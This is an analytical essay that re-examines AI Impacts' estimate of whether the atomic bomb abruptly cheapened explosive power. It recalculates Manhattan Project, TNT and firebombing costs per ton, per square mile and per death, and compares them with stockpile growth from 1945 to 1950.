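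For the atomic bomb's marginal cost, AI Impacts used an anecdotal price of $25 million, which it converts to $335 million in 2014 dollars. For the average cost, it used total spending of $20 billion, a figure from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and a count of the bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll. That count was nine, of which five had exploded, and it comes from a website answer that cites Chuck Hansen's history *Swords of Armageddon*.

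The last entry is based on an American plan to build about 3,000 weapons for $60 billion, or $20 million each. AI Impacts is wary of this estimate. Some of the weapons seem to have been refurbishments, and the 50-kiloton yield used in the calculation is that of the B61-12, which was designed to be weaker than the bomb it replaced. The older version could reach 360 kilotons, and at that yield the same $20 million would be $56 per ton.

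AI Impacts concludes from these figures that nuclear weapons may not have improved explosive power per dollar when they first appeared. It doesn't estimate the size of any discontinuity in cost because it found no long series of prices for explosives. It also cites *Atomic Audit*, a book from a Brookings study of American nuclear spending. According to the book, planners by 1950 regarded nuclear weapons as relatively cheap, "a bigger bang for a buck", but nobody had validated that belief. AI Impacts takes the disagreement as weak evidence that the weapons were neither radically cheaper nor radically more expensive than others. That seems too generous, because a belief the planners never checked is no evidence of what the weapons actually cost.

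### Checking the inputs

The $25 million comes from a story about the Nagasaki mission. Just before take-off, Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost. Sweeney said about $25 million, and Purnell told him to see that they got their money's worth. A pilot had no reason to know the accounts, and it is unclear whether Sweeney meant marginal cost, average cost or just a figure he had heard. It can't have been the average cost at the time, which was hundreds of millions of dollars.

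The project's accounts allow a rough check of Sweeney's number. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, at $390 million through the end of 1945. Construction took about two thirds of spending across the project and 89% at the gaseous diffusion plant. If Hanford's share was between the two, running the plant cost between $43 million and $130 million. Three of the first four nuclear devices used plutonium, so each needed between $14 million and $43 million worth of plant operation. This estimate leaves out the cost of designing and assembling the bombs, but it includes the cost of plutonium that Hanford made in the last months of 1945, too late for those three devices. Sweeney's number falls within the range and is probably about right for a plutonium bomb in 1945, though the true figure could easily be twice as high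 or half as much.

The companion blog post misstates the yield of an early nuclear weapon. Grace writes that a "200kt" weapon cost about $25 million, close to the $21 million price of the equivalent TNT. The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 20 kilotons, the figure in the case study, and the comparison only works at that size. At 44 cents a pound, 20,000 tons of TNT cost $17.6 million, and 200,000 tons cost $176 million. A 200-kiloton bomb at $25 million would have cost about a seventh as much as the equivalent TNT, and the post would have reached the opposite conclusion.

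The TNT price has the wrong date. AI Impacts labels it 1920, but the hearings concerned a deficiency bill for 1918. Consumer prices rose by about a third between those two years, so the correction makes TNT more expensive in 2014 dollars, at about $13,800 a ton instead of $10,500. That brings it even closer to the atomic bomb's marginal $16,800. The ammonium nitrate figure is also on the low side, because $1.18 corresponds to the bottom of the range that the subcommittee heard. The top of the range gives about $8,700 a ton. (AI Impacts also uses 2,000-pound tons where the convention for TNT equivalent implies tonnes of 2,205 pounds, which makes all the chemical prices 10% too low.)

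A larger problem is that the TNT price used in the comparison dates from 1918. *Women of the 'Powder Plant'* (Baxter 2021), a history of an explosives works in Tennessee, gives a price of 15 cents a pound at the start of the Second World War. That is $300 a ton, or about $4,000 in 2014 dollars using the multiplier AI Impacts applied to the bomb. At that price, the atomic bomb's marginal cost per ton of explosive power was about four times that of TNT.

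Other explosives were getting cheaper quickly. RDX, which is more powerful than TNT, cost $1.60 a pound when the war began, and armies had long considered it too expensive and too dangerous. The Tennessee works learned to make it on a continuous production line and mixed it with TNT and a little wax to make Composition B. Composition B cost 30 cents a pound when production started in May 1943 and 10 cents by August 1945. With a relative effectiveness factor of about 1.33, the 1945 price works out to $150 per ton of TNT equivalent, half the price of TNT at the start of the war.

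AI Impacts also misdates the Manhattan Project total, treating Brookings' $20 billion as 2014 dollars when Brookings gives all its figures in 1996 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about half between 1996 and 2014, so the total should be nearer $30 billion. AI Impacts also quotes a total of $26 billion from Wikipedia, which is in 2014 dollars. The average cost of the first nine bombs was $168,000 a ton using the $30 billion total, or $144,000 using the $26 billion total, instead of $111,000. A smaller problem is that the spending stops in August 1945 while the bomb count runs to the summer of 1946. Including another year of operating the plants would raise the average further.

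All these comparisons set a finished nuclear weapon against bare explosive. AI Impacts and Grace both acknowledge this, and AI Impacts says it may make conventional bombs look much cheaper than they were. A conventional bomb also needs a steel case, a fuse and labour to fill it. These would have to cost about three times as much as the TNT inside for the finished bomb to match the atomic bomb's marginal cost. Neither source gives a price for a finished conventional bomb, so it is uncertain how much of the fourfold gap would remain.

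### The same comparison in 1945 dollars

We can avoid most of these problems by leaving the money in the dollars of the time and dividing directly. The Manhattan Project cost close to $2 billion. Ord puts the total at $1.83 billion to August 1945. Brookings puts it at $1.89 billion to the end of that year, excluding the cost of adapting bombers. This was a lot for one weapon but not for the war as a whole. Ord calculates that it equalled nine days of American war spending, and that the United States spent one and a half times as much on bombs, mines and grenades.

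The number of bombs to divide this by is less clear. Brookings counts four devices by August 1945: one tested in New Mexico, two dropped on Japan, and one unused. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist who wrote about the bomb soon after the war, did not know the number and used 20 as an illustration. This put the cost of each bomb at $100 million, about the price of an *Iowa*-class battleship, and he suspected the real figure was higher.

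Brodie expected the price to fall quickly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had told a Senate committee that capital investment spent or committed by the end of June 1945 came to $1.595 billion. Only about $400 million had gone on operating costs by the time the bombs fell. Capital's share is larger here than Ord's two thirds, partly because Groves included research and housing for workers. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, estimated that the unit cost should come down to around $1 million even if nobody improved the production process or the plants. That was less than the price of two heavy bombers.

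The table counts every atomic bomb at 20 kilotons.

| What is counted | Cost per bomb | 1945 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent | Multiple of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending to August 1945, 4 devices | $440 million | 22,000 | 73 |
| $2 billion, 9 bombs | $222 million | 11,100 | 37 |
| $2 billion, 20 bombs (Brodie's illustration) | $100 million | 5,000 | 17 |
| Sweeney's price | $25 million | 1,250 | 4 |
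| Oppenheimer's forecast | $1 million | 50 | 0.17 |
| TNT at 15 cents a pound | – | 300 | 1 |
| Composition B at 10 cents a pound | – | 150 | 0.5 |

The atomic bomb therefore cost between one-sixth as much as TNT and 73 times as much for the same explosive power, depending on how the cost of the factories is counted. AI Impacts' finding that the costs were about equal lies within this range, but it depends on pairing a pilot's recollection with the price of TNT in an earlier war.

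The figures down to Sweeney's price are based on money the government had spent or bombs it had built, though Brodie's 20 is a generous guess. Oppenheimer's $50 a ton is a forecast of what existing plants would do. The cost of explosive power did not fall abruptly in August 1945, because by every figure based on what had happened by then, an atomic bomb cost more than the TNT it replaced. But the American government had already bought the plants that could lower the cost, and someone who knew Oppenheimer's estimate could have predicted a large fall.

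Whether and how soon the atomic bomb would become as cheap as TNT per unit of explosive power depends on its marginal cost, which is estimated at either $1 million or $25 million per bomb. At $1 million, the average cost, including the original $2 billion, would match TNT at $300 a ton after 400 bombs. At $25 million, it would never match, because the marginal cost alone is above the price of the equivalent TNT.

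Including the cost of factories raises the price of chemical explosives by a smaller factor than that of the atomic bomb. The Tennessee works that made Composition B cost $100 million and produced 434,000 tons during the war. Spreading that cost over the output adds about 11 cents a pound, which roughly doubles the August 1945 price of 10 cents. For the atomic bomb, using average instead of marginal cost multiplies the price by nine if the total is spread over nine bombs, and by more than 17 if it is spread over four.

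The accounts also give some idea of how much the rush added. Ord finds that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the uranium plants stood, cost $1.19 billion through the end of 1945. By August it had produced the material for one bomb. Without Oak Ridge, the project would have spent about $700 million on three plutonium devices, or $11,700 a ton, roughly half of what it actually spent per ton. (This is a little unfair to Oak Ridge, which also had a small pilot reactor that helped the plutonium programme.)

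Halving the cost still leaves the bomb almost 40 times as expensive as TNT on the same accounting. The unused route explains only part of the difference between an expensive first bomb and a cheap later one. Most of the difference comes from the size of the plants and how little they had produced by August 1945. The United States also couldn't have known in 1942 that it should drop the uranium route. Plutonium bombs turned out to need implosion, which was very difficult to get right, so uranium was the safer choice for a weapon, though it cost more to produce.

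### The price of later warheads

Oppenheimer's forecast had come true by about 1960. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, was promoting nuclear explosions for digging harbours and canals, and it published prices for interested companies. A fission device of a few tens of kilotons would cost about $750,000 to make and fire. That is about $460,000 in 1945 dollars, or around $20 per ton of TNT.

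In his 1963 article *Excavation with Nuclear Explosives*, Gerald Johnson, a physicist at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, estimated that the price of a nuclear explosive depended very little on its power.

| Yield | Price of the explosive | Dollars per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | $500,000 | 500 |
| 10 kilotons | $500,000 | 50 |
| 100 kilotons | $750,000 | 7.50 |
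| 1 megaton | $1,000,000 | 1 |

A thousand times the energy costs only twice as much, because the main expense is producing any nuclear explosion at all. The price per ton therefore falls almost in proportion to the increase in yield. The Commission's own list also includes yields of up to 5 megatons for about $1 million, or 20 cents a ton, with 95% of the energy from fusion. Adjusted for inflation, a one-kiloton device at $500 a ton was no cheaper than TNT had been during the war.

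The one-megaton price, about 60 cents a ton in 1945 dollars, is some 2,000 times lower than Sweeney's $1,250. Over fifteen years, tons of TNT equivalent per dollar grew by about 66% a year, close to the 60% annual growth in the record for energy per kilogram. Part of the reason both measures rose so quickly after 1945 is that a hydrogen bomb releases far more energy than a fission bomb but is only somewhat heavier and more expensive. The measures started from different points, however. The first bomb was 2,500 times better than the best chemical explosive per kilogram, but about four times worse than TNT per dollar.

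These prices may not include a full share of the cost of the plants and the research, because the Commission was trying to attract customers and Johnson's figures come from published estimates for military explosives. They also exclude the cost of the rest of the arsenal. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts total American spending on nuclear weapons through 1996 at $5,481 billion in 1996 dollars, about 250 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in the same dollars. That total covers the whole programme, not just making warheads. Warheads also did not keep getting cheaper. The 2013 plan's price of $20 million per warhead was about two and a half times the Commission's 1960 price of $1 million, after inflation, for a weapon with a twentieth of the yield.

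To express the improvement in cost as years of progress, as AI Impacts does for energy, we need a trend in the price of explosives before 1945. The two prices for TNT give a crude one. TNT fell from 44 cents a pound in 1918 to 15 cents around 1940, or about 4.5% a year after inflation, though the 1918 price is a wartime one and was probably unusually high. At that rate, going from TNT at $300 a ton to Oppenheimer's $50 would be about 39 years of progress, well above AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a substantial discontinuity. The price of Composition B fell by about 39% a year between 1943 and 1945, and at that rate the same improvement would be less than four years of progress. That fall came from a single new plant getting up to speed and could not have continued for long, but the Composition B prices are the only series here that covers the years just before the bomb.

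The larger improvement, from TNT to the megaton device of 1960, is a factor of about 500, which is about 136 years of progress on the slower trend in roughly 20 years. It would count as a large discontinuity if it had happened in one step, but it was spread over the whole period in which engineers were learning to build hydrogen bombs. Each year after 1945 brought about 11 years of improvement at the old rate.

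## Wartime and later estimates: the cost of delivered destruction

TNT cost about 15 cents a pound at the start of the Second World War, but delivering a pound of it to the enemy cost about $10. Robert Oppenheimer gave the second figure to a Senate committee in December 1945, when Senator Thomas Hart asked why he had called atomic weapons cheap. By these figures, the explosive made up 1.5% of the total. The rest was spent on bombers, crews, fuel, airfields and lost planes, and a single plane with an atomic bomb could save most of that.

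Oppenheimer counted an atomic bomb as 10,000 tons of TNT, which he said understated the energy it released. Delivering that much TNT, or 20 million pounds, would cost $200 million at $10 a pound. He told Hart that an atomic bomb and the equipment for delivering it would cost far less. He put the bomb's cost advantage at more than 100 times for the same tonnage and between 10 and 100 times for the same area destroyed. He added that an atomic bomb would not be the weapon to use on a target as small as three houses.

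Oppenheimer didn't know whether the $10 figure was reliable, but he called it "surely not a crazy one" and believed Army Ordnance used it. He also said that he had no accurate cost for the bomb and could not have revealed it anyway. But he had given a strong hint a few weeks earlier in *Atomic Weapons*, a speech to the American Philosophical Society (Oppenheimer, 1946). He said it was easy to think the bombs very expensive, because the project had cost $2 billion and the United States had dropped only two. For any serious production programme, he said, a cost estimated that way would be too high by a factor of about a thousand. This implies a cost of around $1 million per bomb, the same as his forecast that Brodie used.

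John Ptak, a dealer in old science books, transcribed the Senate testimony from the printed hearings. He also sold a typescript containing a similar calculation by William Shockley, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. *William Shockley on the Economics of the “Atomic Bomb Art”* (Ptak, 2013) describes the typescript, five pages that Shockley wrote in late 1945 for a group working on atomic policy under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. Shockley put the cost of destruction at about $600,000 per square mile with atomic bombs and $6,500,000 with ordinary ones. Ptak summarises this as a hundredfold saving, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 11. Shockley's own sentence, which Ptak quotes, gives a range of 10 to 100, and the dollar figures support only the bottom of it. Shockley expected the cost per square mile to fall by another factor of ten,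 and he worried that such low costs would let small nations do great damage.

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Manhattan Project's district engineer, made the same argument to reporters by counting planes. According to *Atomic Bombs Are Called Cheaper to Use Than TNT*, a newspaper story, he said that atomic bombing was cheaper in money and in men's lives once you counted the 2,000 bombers needed to drop a similar charge. That is about 10 tons per bomber, so at $20,000 per delivered ton of TNT, each flight costs about $200,000. For an atomic bomb of 20,000 tons, the same flight adds only $10 per ton of TNT equivalent. At the $25 million that Charles Sweeney quoted for the Nagasaki bomb, the total is about $1,260 a ton, or 16 times cheaper than delivered TNT. At $1 million per bomb, it is $60 a ton, or 330 times cheaper.

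### Tons and square miles

Senator Hart correctly objected that ordinary bombs spread their damage over a wider area than one big explosion does. The radius of a blast grows only with the cube root of its energy, so one 20-kiloton burst flattens about the same area as 740 separate one-ton bombs (20,000 to the power of two thirds), although it releases 27 times as much energy as all of them together.

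This assumes that somebody can lay the 740 bombs out neatly, with no gaps or overlaps. Bombs that fall at random overlap a lot. If N bombs each flatten an area a, somewhere within a target of area A, then

**share of the target left standing ≈ e^(−Na/A)**

With 740 bombs, Na equals A and 37% of the target survives. Destroying 90% of it takes 2.3 times as many bombs, or about 1,700 tons. Bombs that miss the target increase the tonnage needed.

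After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent a staff to Japan and estimated how much ordinary bombing would have had the same effect. It calculated that causing the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29s, the largest American bombers of the war, carrying 2,100 tons: 1,200 tons of incendiaries, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs meant to kill people. Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s and 1,200 tons. Both estimates assume the average accuracy of the last three months of the war. They are close to the 1,700 tons from the random-bombing formula, but this is partly coincidence because most of the Survey's load would have done its damage by fire.

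Earlier guesses at the number of planes were higher. Philip Morrison, a physicist who helped assemble the bombs on Tinian, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that one plane had done what a strike by 1,000 planes did. Brodie, writing soon afterwards, thought that destroying Hiroshima with conventional bombs would have taken at least 500 sorties. Army Air Forces officers had told the press that two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage. Brodie replied that they were undoubtedly right, but that 500 planes carrying atomic bombs could have destroyed 500 Hiroshimas in the same time. The Survey's figure is less than half of Brodie's, but it supports his argument almost as well.

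The British Mission to Japan also found less blast damage than it would have expected from 20,000 tons of TNT, particularly at Hiroshima. It suggested, as an explanation, that nobody yet knew how fast damage per ton falls as explosions get bigger. Another reason is that the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons, not the 20,000 President Truman had announced.

The table compares the costs of atomic and ordinary bombing under each way of matching the two. It uses a cost of $20,000 to deliver a ton of ordinary bombs and adds $200,000 to the price of each atomic bomb for the flight. The last three columns give how many times cheaper the atomic bomb is, so a figure below 1 means it is more expensive.

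| Ordinary bombs matched to one atomic bomb | Cost to deliver them | Atomic bomb at $1 million | At $25 million | At $222 million (average of the first nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tons (same energy) | $400 million | 330 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 tons (Oppenheimer) | $200 million | 170 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 2,100 tons (Survey, Hiroshima) | $42 million | 35 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 1,200 tons (Survey, Nagasaki) | $24 million | 20 | 1 | 0.1 |
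| 740 tons (cube-root rule, no overlap) | $15 million | 12 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

Oppenheimer's testimony closely matches the $1 million column, where the atomic bomb's advantage is more than 100 times for equal tonnage and between 10 and 100 times for equal area. In the $25 million column, the advantage for equal area is less than two times. The people who called atomic bombing cheap were right to count the cost of delivery, but most of their advantage per square mile came from a price that no bomb had yet reached in 1945.

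### What it cost to burn a square mile

The fire raids on Japan provide a check on Shockley's $6,500,000 per square mile. On 9 March 1945 the B-29s switched from high-altitude bombing with explosives to low-altitude night raids with incendiaries. Over the next ten days they attacked Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe. *Perdition*, a study of a later Tokyo raid, gives the same kind of figures for the night of 13–14 April.

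| Attack | Tons dropped | Square miles burned | Tons per square mile | Cost per square mile at $20,000 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 9 March | 1,667 | 15 | 110 | $2.2 million |
| Four cities, ten days from 9 March | 9,373 | 31 | 300 | $6.0 million |
| Tokyo, 13–14 April | 2,120 | 11.4 | 190 | $3.7 million |

The ten-day campaign cost $6.0 million per square mile destroyed, close to Shockley's figure, although the cost per square mile was much lower in Tokyo than in the other cities. Two days after the Tokyo attack, B-29s dropped a similar load on Nagoya and destroyed only 2 square miles.

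The $10 a pound may be too high for the campaign against Japan. The Americans lost 22 planes in those ten days, and Morrison described the B-29 as a million-dollar craft, so they lost about $22 million of aircraft for 9,373 tons, or a little over a dollar a pound. Losses were far heavier in Europe, where the United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted some 40,000 British and American planes lost or damaged beyond repair in dropping 2.7 million tons, or one plane for every 67 tons. If the true figure for Japan was $5 a pound, every advantage in the larger table above falls by about half.

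The atomic side of Shockley's comparison depends on how much ground a bomb destroys. The Survey found that the bombs flattened a little over 4 square miles at Hiroshima and about 6 in the two cities together, which leaves less than 2 for Nagasaki, where hills protected much of the city. Oppenheimer said the Nagasaki bomb would have destroyed ten square miles or more if there had been that many to destroy. Shockley's $600,000 per square mile implies roughly $2.4 million per bomb if each destroys 4 square miles, and $6 million if each destroys ten. A $25 million bomb on a city like Hiroshima costs about $6 million per square mile destroyed, the same as the fire raids.

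Time's *World War III Preview*, a 1946 review of a collection of essays on atomic war, reports a comparison for the whole campaign against Japan by General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the Army Air Forces. In Arnold's view, the B-29s could have done all their damage to Japan in a single day if they had had atomic bombs from the start, and the bombs would have cost $200 million. The B-29s dropped 147,000 tons on Japan, which at $20,000 a ton comes to $2.9 billion, about fifteen times Arnold's figure, excluding the cost of the flights. At the Survey's rates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, matching those 147,000 tons would have taken between 70 and 120 atomic bombs. Arnold's $200 million would cover that many only if each cost between $1.7 million and $2.9 million. At Sweeney's price, it would have bought eight.

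### Counting deaths

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compared the cost per death instead. He took a thesis's estimate that firebombing cost £5,000 for each person it killed, which he tentatively converted to $10,000, and put the deaths at about 100,000 per atomic bomb. On those figures, killing as many people by firebombing would have cost $1 billion per bomb, or $2 billion for the two, which is what the whole Manhattan Project cost. He concluded that atomic bombs were already competitive with firebombing in 1945, with all their development costs included, and about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 of them.

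Both inputs to Christiano's comparison are uncertain. A wartime pound was worth about $4, so if the thesis counts in wartime money, firebombing cost $20,000 per death and the atomic bombs were twice as cost-effective relative to firebombing as he thought. But the Survey counted about 100,000 dead in the two cities together in 1946, half his figure, which would cancel the first correction. Later estimates that include people who died by the end of 1945 come to around 200,000. His conclusion that the costs were about equal in 1945 is probably correct to within a factor of two or three.

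The Survey's death figures allow another check. The Survey put deaths from air attack in Japan at about 330,000, including those from the atomic bombs. Ordinary bombs caused about 230,000 of these deaths. About 160,000 tons of ordinary bombs were dropped, which at $10 a pound cost $3.2 billion, or about $14,000 per death.

A larger problem is that deaths per bomb depend heavily on where the bomb falls and whether people have taken shelter. NextBigFuture's *Are Nuclear Weapons 100 times Less Effective Than Supposed* quotes a British report estimating that about 20 atomic bombs accurately placed in large cities, or about 80 dropped with the accuracy of wartime area attacks, could have caused the 300,000 civilian deaths from the bombing of Germany. That is between 4,000 and 15,000 deaths per bomb, far fewer than in Japan, but ordinary bombs also killed fewer people per ton in Germany than in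 Japan. Allied planes dropped 1.36 million tons inside Germany, which at $10 a pound cost $27 billion, so each atomic bomb would have replaced between $340 million and $1.4 billion of bombing. Christiano's $1 billion per bomb is within that range.

Comparing attacks by deaths can give a very different result from comparing them by area burned. The April raid on Tokyo involved 327 planes and 2,120 tons of bombs, almost exactly the tonnage that the Survey thought equivalent to the Hiroshima bomb. It burned more than twice as much ground as the atomic bomb did but killed 2,459 people, against the Survey's estimate of 60,000 to 70,000 at Hiroshima. Much of the difference in deaths comes from surprise. In Hiroshima the authorities had sounded the all-clear because there were so few planes, and people were out in the open, whereas people in Tokyo had reason to flee a fleet of 300 bombers. The Survey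 assumed that its 220 hypothetical B-29s would find Hiroshima just as unprepared, which seems to overestimate how many people they would have killed.

The atomic bomb had a large advantage over firebombing for killing people, but a small one for burning buildings. Christiano's estimate of a tenfold saving by 1950 is based on killing people. With his figures of $2 billion for development and $25 million per bomb, 299 bombs would cost an average of $32 million each. That is about 30 times cheaper than $1 billion of firebombing, but only 1.3 times cheaper than the Survey's 2,100 tons of bombs.

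### Few bombs and slow bombers

All these comparisons assume that the bombs were available. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 a year later and 13 at the end of 1947. At the Survey's rate of 2,100 tons per bomb, the nine bombs of 1946 were equivalent to 19,000 tons of ordinary bombing. The B-29s had dropped more than twice that on Japan in July 1945, and the air force had planned to reach 115,000 tons a month if the war went on. The entire American atomic stockpile in 1946 could therefore do about as much damage as five days of bombing at that planned rate. Arnold's one-day raid would have been impossible until about 1949, when the stockpile reached 170.

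Morrison thought the most important difference was the number of people needed, which a comparison of dollar costs also leaves out. On Tinian he watched hundreds of B-29s take off at 15-second intervals, with tens of thousands of specialists to maintain them and tankers full of fuel in the harbour. The atomic mission needed about 25 people from the weapons laboratory, a few huts and one barricaded building. He told the senators that he could imagine 1,000 atomic bombs and an airfield like Tinian's to send them from, but that not even the United States had enough people to build 1,000 Tinians for ordinary bombs. The saving in people would remain even if the saving in dollars turned out to be small, but it also depended on having the 1,000 bombs.

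Several commenters on Christiano's piece object that the planes could not have reached their targets. The early bombs were so heavy that only slow bombers could carry them, and by the late 1940s jet fighters could easily catch a B-29. Single planes crippled Hiroshima and Nagasaki partly because nobody was watching for single planes. This is a good objection to the idea that the United States could have defeated the Soviet Union at will, but a weaker one to the claim about cost, because heavy losses make ordinary bombing expensive too.

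If defenders shoot down half of all bombers on the way in and each bomber costs $1 million, either kind of attack has to send twice as many planes, and each flight costs $500,000 more in expected losses. Delivering the 2,100 tons then takes 420 flights at $700,000 each, or $294 million. Delivering one atomic bomb takes two flights and two bombs, which costs $3.4 million if a bomb costs $1 million and $51 million if it costs $25 million. The atomic bomb's cost advantage rises from 35 to 86 times at the lower bomb price and from 1.7 to 5.7 times at the higher one. The advantage would be smaller if the atomic bomber needed an escort, as Arnold thought it would. Against weak defences, fifty escort flights at $200,000 each would add $10 million to each mission, and an attack with a $1 million bomb would then cost only about a quarter as much as ordinary bombing.

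Heavy losses would have mattered mainly because they used up the stockpile. Brodie gave the example of a country that had 5,000 bombs and needed 500 to destroy its enemy's industry. It could lose nine bombs for every one that hit, at a total cost of $5 billion. He argued that the number of bombs a country had would determine how many it was willing to lose, and that the price of each would hardly matter. He noted that navies had treated battleships the same way, guarding them after Pearl Harbor because there were so few and risking them freely later in the war. With nine bombs in stock, losing half of them on the way would have been a disaster, whatever each one cost.

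Bombers that could carry atomic weapons were also scarce. Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, but tight budgets held the force back until the Korean War.

### Blackett's case that thousands would be needed

The best-known sceptic of the time was Patrick Blackett, a Nobel Prize-winning British physicist who had pioneered the scientific analysis of military operations. His book *Fear, War, and the Bomb* argued that atomic bombs were not a wholly different order of weapon. According to Fowler's (1949) review, Blackett counted one atomic bomb as equal to 2,000 tons of ordinary explosive, almost the same as the Survey's figure for Hiroshima. The Allies had dropped 1.3 million tons on Germany without, in Blackett's view, a decisive result. He estimated that about 400 improved atomic bombs would have done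 the same damage, and concluded that defeating Russia, which was much larger, would take thousands.

Blackett's figure of 400 was reasonable. The secret British report gave a similar estimate of more than 300 atomic bombs, plus about 500,000 tons of ordinary bombs for targets too small to justify an atomic one. Critics mostly attacked the next step in his argument. Volta Torrey, a journalist who had helped write the Bombing Survey, replied in *Letter on Blackett's Book* that Blackett had ignored what the Survey found about choosing targets. Ten plants made 80% of Germany's aviation fuel, and the Allies didn't begin attacking such plants until May 1944. By November the German air force was using 41,000 tons of fuel a month, down from 195,000. Torrey compared a nation to an elephant, which is many times the size of a mouse but still has one brain and one heart, to argue that a country with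 five times the area need not have five times as many vital targets.

Torrey contrasted Blackett's figure of thousands of bombs with the estimate of William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter, that 50 would defeat the Soviet Union. Laurence had allotted one bomb to each of 40 large cities and added ten for the biggest cities and the oil fields of the Caucasus. Scientific American's *A U. S. Physicist's Reply to Professor Blackett* argued that a sudden air attack on military objectives would be decisive in any future war. But in *Blackett's Analysis of the Issues*, Morrison (1949) agreed with Blackett that even 1,000 bombs would not by themselves decide a major war, although Morrison had told the Senate in 1945 that the bomb was a revolution in war. He explained that he and his colleagues had been writing about what the bomb does to people in a city, whereas Blackett was writing about production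 and territory.

The dispute was over how much destruction it takes to win a war, and neither side's answer much changes the cost of a given amount of destruction. If better targeting would have meant fewer atomic bombs, it would also have meant fewer ordinary ones. Atomic bombing is still cheaper by Blackett's own figures. Dropping 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs at $10 a pound cost about $26 billion, which is 65 times the cost of 400 atomic bombs at Oppenheimer's price ($400 million) and 2.6 times their cost at Sweeney's ($10 billion). Even if Russia had needed 2,000 bombs, they would have cost $2 billion at $1 million each, about the same as the Manhattan Project.

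Blackett's argument matters more for timing. The United States had Laurence's 50 bombs by the end of 1948 but did not have 2,000 until 1955.

### When the saving arrived

The stockpile figures allow an estimate of when atomic bombs became the cheaper way to destroy a city. In 1945 General Groves put the cost of continuing to make bombs at $500 million a year, according to Time. The total cost in the table is the original $2 billion plus $500 million for each year after 1945. The average cost is that total divided by the number of bombs in stock plus the five that the United States had exploded by the summer of 1946. The last column is each year's $500 million divided by the number of bombs made that year beyond those immediately needed to replace retired ones.

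| Year | Bombs in stock at the end | Average cost per bomb so far | That year's spending per added bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | $400 million | – |
| 1946 | 9 | $179 million | $56 million |
| 1947 | 13 | $167 million | $125 million |
| 1948 | 50 | $64 million | $14 million |
| 1949 | 170 | $23 million | $4.2 million |
| 1950 | 299 | $15 million | $3.9 million |

The Survey's 2,100 tons would cost $42 million to deliver. The cost of a new atomic bomb fell below that in 1948, and the average cost of all bombs did so in 1949. By 1950 a new atomic bomb cost about a tenth as much as the ordinary bombing it replaced, or a little over a third as much with all development costs included. The average yield of the bombs in stock had also grown from 20 kilotons to 32, enough to destroy about a third more ground by the cube-root rule.

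Groves's figure is a 1945 forecast, and actual spending may have been higher. At $1 billion a year, the average cost in 1949 would have been $34 million, still below the $42 million for ordinary bombing. Halving the $10 a pound matters more, because it would cut the cost of ordinary bombing to $21 million and delay the average-cost crossover by a year.

The cost of delivered destruction therefore fell sharply, but about three or four years after Hiroshima. Until then, destroying a city with an atomic bomb cost more than destroying it with a fleet of B-29s, unless we ignore what the plants had cost. The fall in 1948 and 1949 looks abrupt compared with the three years before it, and it came when an industry that had started slowly began to produce bombs in quantity.

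Whether the atomic bomb would meet AI Impacts' standard for a discontinuity depends on how fast ordinary bombing had been getting cheaper. A tenfold saving by 1950 would put the technology ten years ahead of schedule if the earlier trend was slower than about 15% a year, because a tenfold improvement takes 15 years at that rate and only five had passed. If development costs are included, the trend would have to be slower than about 7% a year.

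Nobody has published a long series of such costs, and the last few months of the war would distort one. Before 9 March 1945 the B-29s had bombed Japan mostly from about 30,000 feet, and less than 10% of their bombs hit the target areas. They had dropped only 7,180 tons in over three months. The first low-level fire raid then burned 15 square miles of Tokyo with 1,667 tons. The cost of destroying a Japanese city probably fell severalfold that night, even though the Americans used planes and chemicals they already had. The atomic bombs of 1950 would therefore look far ahead of a trend drawn through 1944 but behind one drawn through the spring of 1945.

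## Surveys of many technologies: how often a measure jumps

The atomic bomb is a single case, and it became famous because it was so unusual. Finding out how often measures jump, and whether measures of cost jump as often as others, requires looking at many technologies. AI Impacts began doing this in 2015. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, the group offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples of abrupt progress. Its list of large jumps then had two entries, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and five years later it had ten.

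### Ninety suggestions

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions, some through the bounty and some by asking on Facebook and Quora. Its researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. For each technology they examined, they looked for historical records of a quantity that the invention should have improved, and they often set the case aside if they found none. They left out measures that would jump for silly reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

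Next they worked out how fast each measure had been improving before each new record. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed something else, and leaned towards an exponential in doubtful cases. They took the average rate between the first and last points of the period they thought relevant, rather than fitting a curve through all the points, so the result depends heavily on where that period starts. If progress sped up, they waited for a third fast point before treating it as a new trend. Then they calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented.

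This procedure produces many unreliable jumps. Columbus's second voyage, for example, came out as 1,465 years ahead of the trend in speed across the Atlantic, because the only earlier points were from 999 and 1492. The survey doesn't label such cases "robust". An argon flash of 1943, an explosive light source, was about 1,000 years ahead in light intensity, but Grace didn't count it as robust.

### Ten large jumps, none of them in cost

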